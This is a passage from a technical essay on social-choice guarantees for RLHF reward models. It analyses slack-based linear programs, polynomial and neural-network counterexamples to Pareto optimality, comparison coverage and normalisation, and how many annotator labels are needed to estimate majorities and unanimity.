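- −t(x) ≤ s(x) ≤ t(x) for every candidate x
- ⟨θ, φ(x) − φ(y)⟩ + s(x) − s(y) ≥ η for every required pair, x over y
- −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every weight

The variables t(x) are a standard way to keep the problem linear. At the optimum, each t(x) equals the absolute value of s(x), so the program minimises the total absolute slack.

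Nasipuri and colleagues keep the weights in a box because, without it, a large enough θ could meet every required gap and leave no slack to measure. That can happen only when a linear reward can order all the required pairs correctly. For the candidates on the line, suppose the required pairs are 1 over 0 and 1 over 2. Adding the two constraints cancels θ and leaves

2s(1) − s(0) − s(2) ≥ 2η,

so the total slack is at least η however large θ is. The box matters most when the ranking is feasible, because it can then force slack that a longer θ would have made unnecessary. It is the same kind of budget that Hollender and Kraiczy describe for weight limits in ordinary training.

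### Handling majority cycles

Nasipuri and colleagues' simplest version, LP1, requires the order to match every unanimous pair and, if the majorities contain no cycle, every majority pair. A single cycle removes all the majority constraints. In their example, four candidates have one feature each: F at 0, G at 1, H at 2 and W at 1.5. Three voters rank them W, F, G, H; W, G, H, F; and H, F, G, W. Two of the three voters put W first, but the majority constraints are removed because F beats G, G beats H and H beats F. No pair is unanimous either, so LP1 has no constraints on the order and can return θ = 1 with no slack, which puts H first.

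The next version, LP2, drops only some of the majority pairs. It counts each candidate's majority defeats, orders the candidates from fewest defeats to most, and drops every majority pair whose winner comes after its loser in this order. In the example, W has no defeats and the others have two each. If ties break alphabetically, the order is W, F, G, H, and LP2 drops only H over F.

When every voter ranks all the candidates, this procedure never drops a unanimous pair. Suppose everyone prefers x to y. As in the PO proof for Copeland RLHF, y loses to x and to every candidate that beats x. So y has more defeats than x and comes later in the order, which means the pair points forwards and is kept.

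LP2 also keeps every pair that includes a Condorcet winner. The winner has no defeats and every other candidate has at least one, so the winner comes first in the order. The constraints then put its reward above all the others, which gives Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. PMC holds because LP2 drops no pairs when there is no cycle.

The ordering comes from *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, by Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra. They proved that it reverses at most five times as many majorities as the best possible order, and they constructed cases in which the ratio comes close to five however ties are broken. LP2 may therefore drop several times more majority pairs than necessary. Nasipuri and colleagues also mention weighting each defeat by its vote share, which Coppersmith and colleagues point out is Borda's method. Borda can place a Condorcet winner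 below another candidate, so the guarantee for Condorcet winners requires the unweighted count.

Nasipuri and colleagues say their solution needs no assumptions about how the comparisons were collected, but the argument for unanimous pairs depends on complete rankings. Suppose y has been compared only with x, everyone prefers x to y, and x has lost to two other candidates. Then y has one defeat and x has two, so LP2 drops the unanimous pair if there is a cycle anywhere in the data. Dropping only backward pairs that lie on a cycle would avoid this error. But if the unanimous labels form a cycle, no reward can satisfy them all.

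*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates the same two obstacles for reward models in general. The features may not distinguish responses well enough, or no single score may be able to express the preferences, because the reward differences around any cycle must sum to zero. Slack removes only the first obstacle, and LP2 handles the second by leaving some majority preferences unsatisfied.

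### The reward that survives training

A language model in training constantly produces new responses. These have no votes and therefore no slack, so the reward model can score them only with its linear part, as Nasipuri and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantees cover the reward with slack on the candidates that the voters ranked, but developers would deploy the reward without slack.

The linear reward can rank the same candidates differently with and without the slack. For F, G, H and W, LP2 sets θ to −η and gives W a slack of 2.5η. W, which most voters put first, ranks first when the slack is included, but the ranking without it is F, G, W, H.

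No linear reward could have put W first, because W's feature lies between those of F and H. But the linear part can also violate unanimous preferences that another linear reward would respect. When voters submit complete rankings, every unanimous pair is one of the majority pairs that LP2 keeps, so the constraints depend only on which candidate the majority prefers in each pair. If LP2 always breaks ties between equally good solutions the same way, its linear part is the output of a C1 rule, and the theorem of Ge and colleagues implies that it violates PO for some profile. The theorem doesn't apply to the reward with slack, because that reward isn't linear.

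Statisticians used rewards of this form earlier, for a different purpose. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) adds an intrinsic score for each item to a linear function of its features, and fits both by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) assumes that only a few items need an intrinsic score. In these models the score estimates a real strength that the features don't capture. Slack is harder to interpret, because the program makes it only as large as needed to produce the required order, and often either candidate in a pair could receive it.

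### How large a gap to require

Nasipuri and colleagues define the best attainable margin as the largest value of the smallest gap over all θ in the box. They prove that if a linear reward can satisfy all the required pairs, the total slack is zero exactly when η is at most this margin. A positive total therefore doesn't show that the ranking is infeasible.

For the six-candidate example, the value is easy to work out. The majority's ranking is a, a', b, b', c', c, and its smallest gaps are between near-copies:

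- a over a' and b over b': eθ₁
- c' over c: e(dθ₂ − θ₁)

Raising θ₂ widens the gap for the last pair and doesn't affect the other two, so θ₂ = 1. Raising θ₁ widens the first two gaps and narrows the last one, so the smallest gap is largest when all three are equal. This happens at θ₁ = d/2, where each gap is de/2. The remaining pairs have larger gaps if e < 1/2. With d = 1/2 and e = 0.01, the smallest gap can be at most 0.0025 without slack.

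Suppose an engineer sets η = 0.01. Slack has to cover the shortfall on each pair. Raising θ₁ reduces the shortfall on two pairs and increases it on one, so LP2 raises θ₁ all the way to 1. At θ = (1, 1), the linear part puts c' 0.005 below c, and a total slack of 0.015 restores the right order. Without the slack, the reward reverses the pair on which everyone agrees, as the reward learned with the Bradley–Terry loss does, although a linear reward could have ranked all six candidates correctly. In this example the linear part reverses that pair once η exceeds de, or 0.005, so a smaller η is safer.

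The feasibility program from the first section checks whether a linear reward can satisfy all the required pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues give an equivalent test. No linear reward works exactly when the pairs can be given nonnegative weights, at least one of them positive, that make the weighted feature differences sum to zero. With such weights, the weighted reward gaps also sum to zero for every θ, so the gaps cannot all be positive. On the line, the pair 1 over 0 has a feature difference of 1 and the pair 1 over 2 has a difference of −1, so equal positive weights prove that no linear reward satisfies both.

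### Counting reversals instead of measuring slack

The linear part that needs the least slack doesn't always make the fewest mistakes. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate this with one voter and four candidates, A, B, C and D, who each have one feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The voter ranks them C, B, D, A. A positive θ ranks them D, C, B, A, which reverses two of the voter's six pairs. A negative θ ranks them A, B, C, D, which reverses four.

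With η = 1, the LP2 solution has the negative weight θ = −1/62, or about −0.016, and a total slack of 3.03. For any positive θ, the total slack is 4 + 60θ. D's feature is so far from the others that even a small positive weight lifts D well above B and C, and the slack must cover the whole distance. LP2 penalizes how far candidates are out of place, regardless of how many pairs that affects.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each required pair that the linear part fails. A variable u for each pair is 1 if the linear gap is below η and 0 otherwise, and the new objective is

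total slack + λ · (sum of u over the required pairs).

They prove that raising λ never increases the number of failed pairs, and that beyond a certain value the program minimises that number. In the example, the integer program's solution changes to θ = 1 once λ exceeds about 30.5. This solution has only two reversals, but its total slack is 64.

They equate failed pairs with reversed pairs, which is right only if η is small enough. In the six-candidate example with η = 0.01, the vector (1/4, 1) ranks every pair correctly but fails three of them, because the gaps between near-copies are only 0.0025. The vector (1, 1) fails only one pair, but it ranks that pair in the wrong order. The integer program returns (1, 1) for every value of λ.

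Integer programs can take very long to solve, so Nasipuri and colleagues relax this one to a linear program, LP3, in which u can be any number from zero up. At the optimum, u is then the amount by which the pair falls short:

u = max(0, η − (linear reward of x − linear reward of y)).

This is the hinge loss from the first section, with η in place of 1, applied to majority labels. As λ grows, LP3's linear part approaches the minimiser of a majority-label loss with limited weights. An engineer can therefore minimise the penalty by gradient descent on small batches, without solving a large program. But LP3 also has the weaknesses of majority labels. Its linear part is still C1, so no value of λ guarantees PO. If unanimous pairs had a larger penalty than other majority pairs, it would no longer be a C1 rule, but Nasipuri and colleagues don't try this.

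The relaxation also loses the benefit in the four-candidate example. According to the published account, LP3 with λ = 30 finds θ = 0.0158, with two reversals and a total slack of 4.95, but the program as printed does not give this result. The total shortfall is 5.10 at θ = −1/62 and 6.88 at θ = 0.0158, and the slack, the other part of the objective, is also lower at −1/62. LP3 therefore returns the negative weight, which makes four reversals, for every λ.

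### Bounds on the total slack

Setting θ = 0 and spacing the slacks η apart can produce any ranking of m candidates. For six candidates, the slacks are 2.5η, 1.5η, 0.5η and their negatives, whose absolute values add up to 9η. In general, the total is η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so LP2 never needs a larger total.

For LP3, Nasipuri and colleagues prove that the total slack is at most the smaller of

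η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη|P| and (η + Δ√k)⌊m²/4⌋.

|P| is the number of required pairs, k is the number of features, and Δ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of a required pair. The second bound doesn't contain λ because a linear reward with weights in the box can misorder a pair by at most Δ√k, which limits the slack needed to correct it however heavily the program penalises failed pairs.

They also show that some cases need almost this much. If the feature vectors are so close together that no linear gap can exceed η/2, slack must supply at least η/2 of every required gap. The total slack is then at least (η/2)⌊m²/4⌋, even when all voters submit the same ranking.

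Nasipuri and colleagues point out that choosing η below about 1/m² keeps LP2's total slack below a constant. But this also shrinks the gaps the slack has to create, so the total divided by η is a better measure of how badly the features fit. Tiny gaps also have little effect on later training. If two responses differ in reward by 0.00001, the usual objective with β = 1 changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.00001, so the language model hardly learns to prefer the better response even though the ranking satisfies the axioms.

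### Tests on synthetic rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues compared the linear parts of LP2 and LP3 with a linear Bradley–Terry model. They drew rankings from a Mallows model, which scatters voters' rankings around a reference ranking by an adjustable amount. They generated the reference ranking from a random linear reward, so it was always feasible. They set η to 0.00001 and λ to 10.

With 11 voters, 50 candidates and 25 features, LP3 reversed the fewest required pairs at every level of disagreement, and LP2 used the least slack. The Bradley–Terry model reversed many more pairs, and the gap grew as the voters' rankings spread out. With six candidates and five features, where every ranking is feasible, neither LP2 nor LP3 reversed any pair. In a separate test that raised λ from 0 to 200, the total shortfall fell steadily, while the share of reversed pairs fell overall but not at every step.

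### Tests on the Habermas Machine data

The real rankings come from experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a group might agree on. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it as a simulated election, in which one language model writes statements based on the participants' written opinions and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The dataset also includes the participants' own rankings. In the version published by PrefLib, each of the 2,710 files covers one group of five people who could rank four statements on a topic.

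Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of these questions at a time, which gives 2,000 candidates. A small pretrained model turned each question and statement into 768 features. Nobody compared statements from different questions, so a pair is unanimous if all five people in a single group agreed on it. The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the required pairs were unanimous.

| Method | All required pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Run time |
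|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP2 | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| LP3 | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |

LP3 reversed 92% fewer pairs, an improvement from 17.51% to 1.39%. Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is in percentage points. The difference between LP2 and LP3 is small compared with the standard deviation between samples, which was about one percentage point.

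These rates were all measured on the pairs used to fit the methods. The paper reports none for held-out questions, although the linear part is used alone in order to score new responses. A model with this many features can fit its training data closely without having learned much. A complete majority ranking of four statements gives three constraints between neighbours, so 500 questions give about 1,500 constraints for 768 weights to satisfy.

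The results with fewer features support this interpretation. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the comparison after compressing the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

| Features | All pairs, LP3 | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, LP3 | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
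| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 (uncompressed) | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With 150 features, LP3's overall advantage shrinks to about two percentage points. LP2 also needs more slack, a total of 0.0126 compared with 0.0021 with 768 features. For reference, θ = 0 would require a total slack of up to 4η per question, or up to 0.02 for all 500 questions.

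On unanimous pairs, the Bradley–Terry model did better than LP3 in all four of these 500-question runs with compressed features. In smaller runs on 100 questions, it did slightly better with 100 features, but LP3 did better with 25, 50 or 75. LP3 probably does worse in some runs because it penalizes failing a three-to-two majority as much as failing a unanimous pair by the same amount, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss counts every vote. When the weights can't satisfy everyone, LP3 gets some unanimous pairs wrong in order to get a larger number of narrow majorities right. In those 500-question runs, it had fewer violations in total but violated PO more often.

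The comparison also puts the Bradley–Terry model at a disadvantage. Nasipuri and colleagues kept its weights in the same box, which hardly restricts a program that requires gaps of only 0.00001 but can restrict a loss that favours much larger ones. They trained it with a general-purpose constrained optimiser and stopped after at most 100 iterations, so the run times reflect the choice of optimiser as well as the method. They also didn't test the logistic loss on majority labels, a comparison that would show how much of LP3's advantage comes from the slack and how much from replacing votes with majority labels.

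## Keeping the standard loss and changing the model or the data

A developer might prefer to keep ordinary Bradley–Terry training and instead try a more flexible reward model or better-chosen comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy studied both options.

Bradley–Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) when each response's reward can be set freely and the comparisons are complete. In that case, it ranks responses by Borda points. A response that everyone prefers to another gets more points from every voter, so it also gets a higher reward. Linear rewards don't satisfy PO, so more flexible models, such as polynomials or neural networks, seem like a natural fix.

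### Polynomial rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and any other strictly convex, differentiable loss that has a lower bound and a positive slope at zero.

The proof uses two features. Two thirds of the voters care only about the first and one third only about the second, and both groups want more of the feature they care about. For polynomials of degree 1, four candidates are enough:

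- a = (0, 0)
- a' = (t, t), where t is a tiny positive number
- b = (1.52, −2.04)
- c = (1.88, −2.76)

From best to worst, the majority ranks them c, b, a', a and the minority ranks them a', a, b, c. The two groups agree only that a' is better than a.

Suppose first that a' and a coincide. If each reward could be set freely, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest with a at 0, b at about 0.52 and c at about 0.88. Only the weights (−1, −1) give exactly these rewards, because two reward gaps determine two weights. Training therefore puts a negative weight on both features, although nobody wants less of either. Moving a' to (t, t) hardly changes the weights, so a' scores about 2t below a.

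A polynomial of higher degree d has more coefficients, so Hollender and Kraiczy add more disputed candidates. They place d + 1 of them on each of d parallel lines, at points where the weights (−1, −1) again give the ideal rewards. If another polynomial of degree d gave the same rewards, the difference between the two would be zero at d + 1 points on each line, and therefore along the whole of each line. The difference would then be a constant times a product of d factors, one per line. It would also be zero at a, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are the same. The best polynomial is still the linear one that reverses a' and a.

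This takes d(d + 1) + 2 candidates for polynomials of degree d, or 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10. The theorem shows only that no fixed degree works for every set of candidates. For any particular set, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each candidate its own reward, and PO would then hold if the comparisons were complete.

### Neural networks of fixed width

The second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With two features, each unit outputs zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other, so the reward is a surface of flat, tilted pieces that meet at creases, with at most one crease per unit.

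A network might avoid the reversal by placing a crease close to the near-duplicate pair. Hollender and Kraiczy prevent this by arranging the disputed candidates in parallel strips, one per unit, with the ideal rewards rising at a different rate in each strip. Each strip has enough candidates that at least three must lie on the same flat piece of any network, and three points that aren't on a line determine that piece's slope. To produce all the required slopes, the network must use every unit, and its creases must run parallel to the strips. No crease can then change the slope around the near-duplicate pair, where the reward falls in a direction that both groups like.

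The construction needs 27 candidates for a network with two units and 1,683 for one with ten units, which has only 41 parameters. The theorem also assumes a finite limit on the size of the parameters. Such a limit caused the reversal by itself in the one-voter example from the section on majority labels, but it doesn't here. The network that reaches the ideal rewards is already within the limit, and the proof works for any larger limit if the near-duplicates are close enough.

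Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen features, and transformers of a fixed architecture, can fail too. Even if this is true, it may matter little for ordinary training sets, because the constructions rely on having many more candidates than parameters, and a reward model with billions of parameters can probably fit tens of thousands of responses almost individually. However, the guarantee for free rewards assumes complete comparisons, and real datasets usually compare each response with only one or a few others.

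### Richer features and cycles

Even a more flexible function of the features gives two responses the same score if their features are identical. If everyone prefers one of them, the tie violates PO. Richer features can solve this problem, but Dong, Yu and Poupart argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features can also create another.

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the features can't tell apart. Write KL(p, q) for the extra logistic loss from predicting a share q when the true share is p. The loss in excess of what perfect knowledge of every p would allow is then

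excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, σ(reward gap)).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures how much information the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting a single score.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. If the model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish the first and third responses. On average, those two beat the second response half the time, so equal rewards fit p̃ perfectly. With both features, the model can tell all three apart, but no rewards can match the shares, because each response would need a reward ln 2 higher than the one it beats, all the way around the cycle. By symmetry, the best fit still gives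 all three the same reward.

| Features used | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The extra feature moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total. Dong and colleagues prove that, as features become richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best. But adding features to an existing set never raises the lowest attainable total, because the model can still be fitted without using the new ones.

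The paper tests the idea on Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers), using pretrained sentence encoders. On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, but the paper plots these results as curves without giving numerical values. The loss was measured on the full dataset, so overfitting can't explain the rise. The agreement cost rose either because the fitting was incomplete or because the larger feature sets didn't contain the smaller ones.

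Cycles raise the loss, but free rewards still respect every unanimous preference. For PO, then, the decomposition gives no reason to prefer coarse features.

### Comparisons as directions

The other option is to change the comparisons. With linear rewards, a voter with vector v prefers x to y exactly when ⟨v, φ(x) − φ(y)⟩ is positive, so each comparison can be represented by the difference vector φ(x) − φ(y). Its direction determines which voters prefer which response, and its length scales the reward gap under a given θ.

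Hollender and Kraiczy use this to extend PO to responses that nobody has compared. If every voter prefers a direction u, meaning that ⟨v, u⟩ is positive for every voter's vector v, then ⟨θ, u⟩ must be positive too. When such directions exist, this is equivalent to requiring θ to be a weighted sum of the voters' vectors, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. In the four-candidate example, the voters' vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the learned (−1, −1) violates PO in every direction that all the voters prefer.

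They then consider ideal data, in which every voter judges every direction equally often and all difference vectors have length 1. They prove that minimising the loss on such data satisfies PO over all directions if at least two voters' vectors point in different directions. The loss function must also be convex, nondecreasing, differentiable and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero.

A mirror image gives a short version of the argument. Suppose that θ violates PO, so some u of length 1 has ⟨v, u⟩ > 0 for every voter but ⟨θ, u⟩ < 0. (If ⟨θ, u⟩ is exactly zero, tilting u slightly makes it negative.) Reflect θ in the plane perpendicular to u:

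θ' = θ − 2⟨θ, u⟩u.

The reflected vector is as long as θ. For every voter,

⟨θ', v⟩ = ⟨θ, v⟩ − 2⟨θ, u⟩⟨v, u⟩,

which is larger than ⟨θ, v⟩, so θ' makes a smaller angle with every voter's vector. Because the data look the same from every direction, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and on its angle to v. At a given length, the loss falls as the angle narrows. So θ' has a lower loss for every voter, and θ can't be the minimiser. The zero vector can't be either, because a small step from zero towards u lowers every voter's loss. The proof needs two different voters because a single voter's loss would keep falling as θ grew, without reaching a minimum.

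By symmetry, setting the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero equates an integral that points along θ with a sum of equally long vectors, one in the direction of each voter's vector. The learned θ therefore points exactly along the average of the voters' vectors after each is scaled to length 1.

### PMC still fails

In the six-candidate example with d = 1/2, the majority's vector is (1, 4) and the minority's is (−1, 0). If the training data covered all directions equally, the average would be about (−0.17, 0.65). This average ranks c' above c, as all voters do, but it also ranks b above a, although two thirds of the voters prefer a. The majority ranking is feasible, so PMC fails.

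Hollender and Kraiczy proved that PMC fails under ideal data for every strictly convex loss that meets their other conditions. If 51% of voters are at (1, 0) and 49% are at (0, 1), PMC over all directions permits only (1, 0), but Bradley–Terry training gives (0.51, 0.49). They doubt that PMC is desirable in this case.

In their original conference abstract, Hollender and Kraiczy claimed that uniform coverage recovers the axiomatic guarantees in general. In the November 2026 revision, they claim only that it recovers PO when lengths are equal. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy's paper with a reweighted loss that enforces both PO and PMC, but it contains no such result. They may be thinking of the reweighted Bradley–Terry loss that Procaccia and colleagues (2025) designed to handle duplicate responses.

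### Why lengths matter

Uniform directions alone are not enough. In Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample, the lengths of the difference vectors trace an ellipse, so vertical comparisons are slightly longer than horizontal ones. Just over half the voters have the vector (1, 1), and the rest have a vector pointing in almost the opposite direction, so the two groups agree only on comparisons in a very narrow range of directions.

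If horizontal and vertical comparisons were equally long, the learned θ would lie close to (1, 1), just inside the range that PO allows. But when vertical comparisons are longer, the same weight produces larger reward gaps on them, and the loss penalizes large gaps when some voters dissent. Training therefore shrinks the vertical weight relative to the horizontal one. If vertical comparisons are 10% longer, θ turns by about one degree, which takes it out of the allowed range when the groups are evenly matched and close enough to opposite.

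The difference vectors may vary in length as long as their lengths vary in the same way in every direction and for every voter. The theorem also covers data that would meet its condition after a linear rescaling of the features. For example, multiplying one feature by ten bunches the difference vectors along that feature, but a linear reward can divide the corresponding weight by ten, so the learned ranking stays the same.

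### Normalising the differences

Engineers can equalise the lengths of the difference vectors without collecting new data. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest dividing each vector by its length before computing the loss. This preserves every linear voter's preferences and gives pairs of near-duplicates the same influence as other pairs.

In the six-candidate example with d = 1/2 and a small e, it moves the Bradley–Terry minimiser from (0.47, 0) to about (0.27, 1.13). The new vector ranks c' above c and produces the whole majority ranking. This is more than the theorem guarantees, since the directions in this example are far from uniform.

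Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, tested a related method, NormBT, on language models trained as reward models. They point out that the Bradley–Terry gradient for the final layer equals the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two responses' features. Pairs of similar responses therefore have little influence, like the near-copies in the six-candidate example. NormBT divides each pair's loss by this distance but leaves the reward gap inside the loss unchanged. For the six candidates, NormBT gives about (0.20, 0.65), which also ranks c' above c.

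The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. Each model was trained on 80,000 comparisons.

| Model and training data | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25% | 73.57% | 75.41% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24% | 76.96% | 71.70% | 76.93% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63% | 80.12% | 77.46% | 80.71% |
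| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31% | 81.48% | 67.05% | 74.60% |

The largest gains came on reasoning, where a right and a wrong answer may differ by a single error. The distances drift as the features change during training, so Xie and colleagues measure them relative to a running average. Without this step, the first model's average fell to 67.78%, well below the standard loss's average. Xie and colleagues didn't test PO, and Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem doesn't cover NormBT because the reward gaps still depend on length.

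Both methods also amplify noise. Annotators may be guessing when two responses are nearly the same, and normalising gives those guesses more influence.

### Finding and filling missing directions

Normalising can't make up for directions missing from the data. Suppose two thirds of voters have the vector (1, 0) and one third have (0, 1), and that every comparison has the difference vector (0.6, −0.8) or (0.8, −0.6). All these vectors have length 1, and the voters split two to one on each comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at about θ = (0.50, −0.50), where both reward gaps equal ln 2. If two alternatives differ by (0.6, 0.8), both groups prefer the first, but this θ gives a reward gap of about −0.10 and so ranks the second higher.

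Adding a few well-chosen comparisons would fix this. If the data contain 1,000 comparisons in each of the two disputed directions, adding 18 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), each judged by all the voters, makes both weights positive and restores PO over all directions. This increases the data by less than 1%. Reweighting could have the same effect if the data already contained a few such comparisons.

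*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) imposes a weaker coverage condition, which in the linear case requires only that the difference vectors span the feature space. If they don't, or if the developer keeps comparing near-duplicates, some weights stay uncertain no matter how much data is collected. The two disputed directions above meet the spanning condition, yet PO is still violated. Coverage good enough to estimate one set of weights can therefore be too uneven to protect unanimous preferences when voters disagree.

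Real features are not uniform. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes how language models' representations often concentrate in a narrow cone, along a few dominant directions. Subtracting one response's features from another's removes what they have in common, but it may not remove the dominant directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares the average preference directions learned from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in 4,096 dimensions. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.033, but the scores they give correlate at 0.610. If responses varied equally in every direction, the cosine and the correlation would be about the same.

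This doesn't settle whether PO is at risk, because a linear stretch of ideal data could produce the same pattern, and the theorem tolerates such a stretch. In that case, normalising the raw difference vectors could do harm, since it would equalise their lengths but leave their directions bunched. It would be safer to rescale the features first, so that the differences vary equally in every direction, and then normalise. The risk to PO depends on how far real differences depart from a linearly stretched version of the ideal, which none of these papers measures.

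Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis (PCA) of the normalised differences. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied PCA to feature differences from 550,000 comparisons, though they aimed to personalise rewards. With features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the direction of greatest variation alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a trained linear reward (73.3%). On a test of user-friendliness, the trained reward scored only 50.6%, while two directions with less variation each scored 79.8%. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 directions using the test results, which inflates the 79.8% figure. Even so, the gap suggests that a standard reward can fail to capture a quality that the features represent.

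Methods for choosing informative comparisons already exist. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects pairs by D-optimal design, a statistical method that aims to make the estimated weights as precise as possible. This approach relies on features that are already informative, and it isn't designed to protect PO. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how to choose comparisons that would protect it.

The theorem assumes a continuous spread of directions, and the paper gives no bound on how many comparisons a finite dataset would need. Developers also can't get a comparison in any direction they choose, because they can only compare responses that people or models have written. In thousands of dimensions, those responses may provide no comparisons in many directions.

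Training the features along with the reward adds another difficulty, because a dataset balanced for one set of features may not stay balanced as the features change. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* freezes the language model for a similar reason, so that changing features don't undermine its bounds on how much data is needed.

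## How much annotation the majority and Pareto rules need

Majority-label training, LCPO and the slack programs all use the majority's choice on each pair, and LCPO also needs to know which pairs everyone agrees on. The theorems assume this information is known. A developer who cares about a population of users has to estimate it from a sample of annotators, which takes far more labels per pair than most preference datasets contain.

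### Estimating a majority

Suppose a share p > 1/2 of the population prefers x to y, and N people drawn at random each label the pair. The majority label counts as wrong if at least half of them choose y.

To bound the chance of this, pick a number w greater than 1. Give each vote for y the value w and each vote for x the value 1/w, then multiply all the values together. If at least half the votes are for y, the product is at least 1. Since the product is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1 can't exceed its average. The votes are independent, so that average is

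(p/w + (1 − p)w)^N.

The best choice is w = √(p/(1 − p)), which gives (4p(1 − p))^(N/2). Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(p − 1/2)², and 1 − z is never more than exp(−z),

P(wrong label) ≤ exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

If annotators split 60–40 on a pair of responses, Hoeffding's bound on the chance that the majority of N labels is wrong is exp(−0.02N), which falls below 1% at 231 labels. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the chance of at least one wrong majority label is at most the sum of the 45 separate chances. Keeping the bound on that sum below 1% takes 421 labels per pair.

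| True split | Labels for one pair | Labels per pair for all 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 23,026 | 42,060 |
| 55–45 | 922 | 1,683 |
| 60–40 | 231 | 421 |
| 80–20 | 26 | 47 |

These numbers are sufficient, but fewer labels would also work. Exact binomial calculations for the 60–40 split give about 135 labels for one pair and about 300 per pair for all 45 pairs. The number needed still grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split, and a developer doesn't know the split in advance.

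The errors on different pairs don't have to be independent, so 421 people who each rank all ten responses would be enough. Collecting the labels one comparison at a time would take 18,945 comparisons for a single prompt.

One wrong label can reverse a majority. If the population's majorities form a ranking and the reversed pair are neighbours in it, they swap places and PMC requires the wrong ranking. Otherwise, the reversal creates a cycle and PMC requires nothing.

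### Estimating unanimity

Unanimity is harder to establish, because a sample can only show that dissent is probably rare, not that everyone agrees. If 5% of the population prefers y to x, ten annotators will still all choose x about 60% of the time. Finding at least one dissenter with 95% probability takes 59 annotators, or 299 if only 1% of the population dissents.

A false unanimous pair is harmful in LCPO, which treats it as a constraint that no majority can override. If different people label different pairs, false unanimous pairs can also contradict each other, and LCPO then returns nothing.

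Adding annotators causes the opposite error. Suppose everyone prefers x, but each person picks the wrong response 2% of the time. A hundred annotators would then all pick x only 13% of the time. In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator, not just a careless few, routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently.

A developer could require only near-unanimity, say 95% agreement, which rarely creates cycles. Anyone with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one pair in a cycle, so the shares of dissenters around the cycle add up to at least 100%. With at most 5% dissent on each pair, a cycle needs at least 20 pairs. But a linear reward may be unable to satisfy all the near-unanimous pairs. With k features and linear voters, a similar argument guarantees a suitable reward only if dissent on every pair is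 below 1/(k + 1), or about 0.05% for 2,048 features.

### One label per pair

Many datasets have only one label per pair, because a second would double the cost. The majority-label loss is then the ordinary loss. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why standard reward modelling works so well in practice. They prove that if exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, training with unrestricted rewards satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency. The proof uses the same win-counting argument as for Copeland RLHF. It doesn't extend to PO or majority consistency, because the labels may be cyclic and no annotator has to name a first choice.

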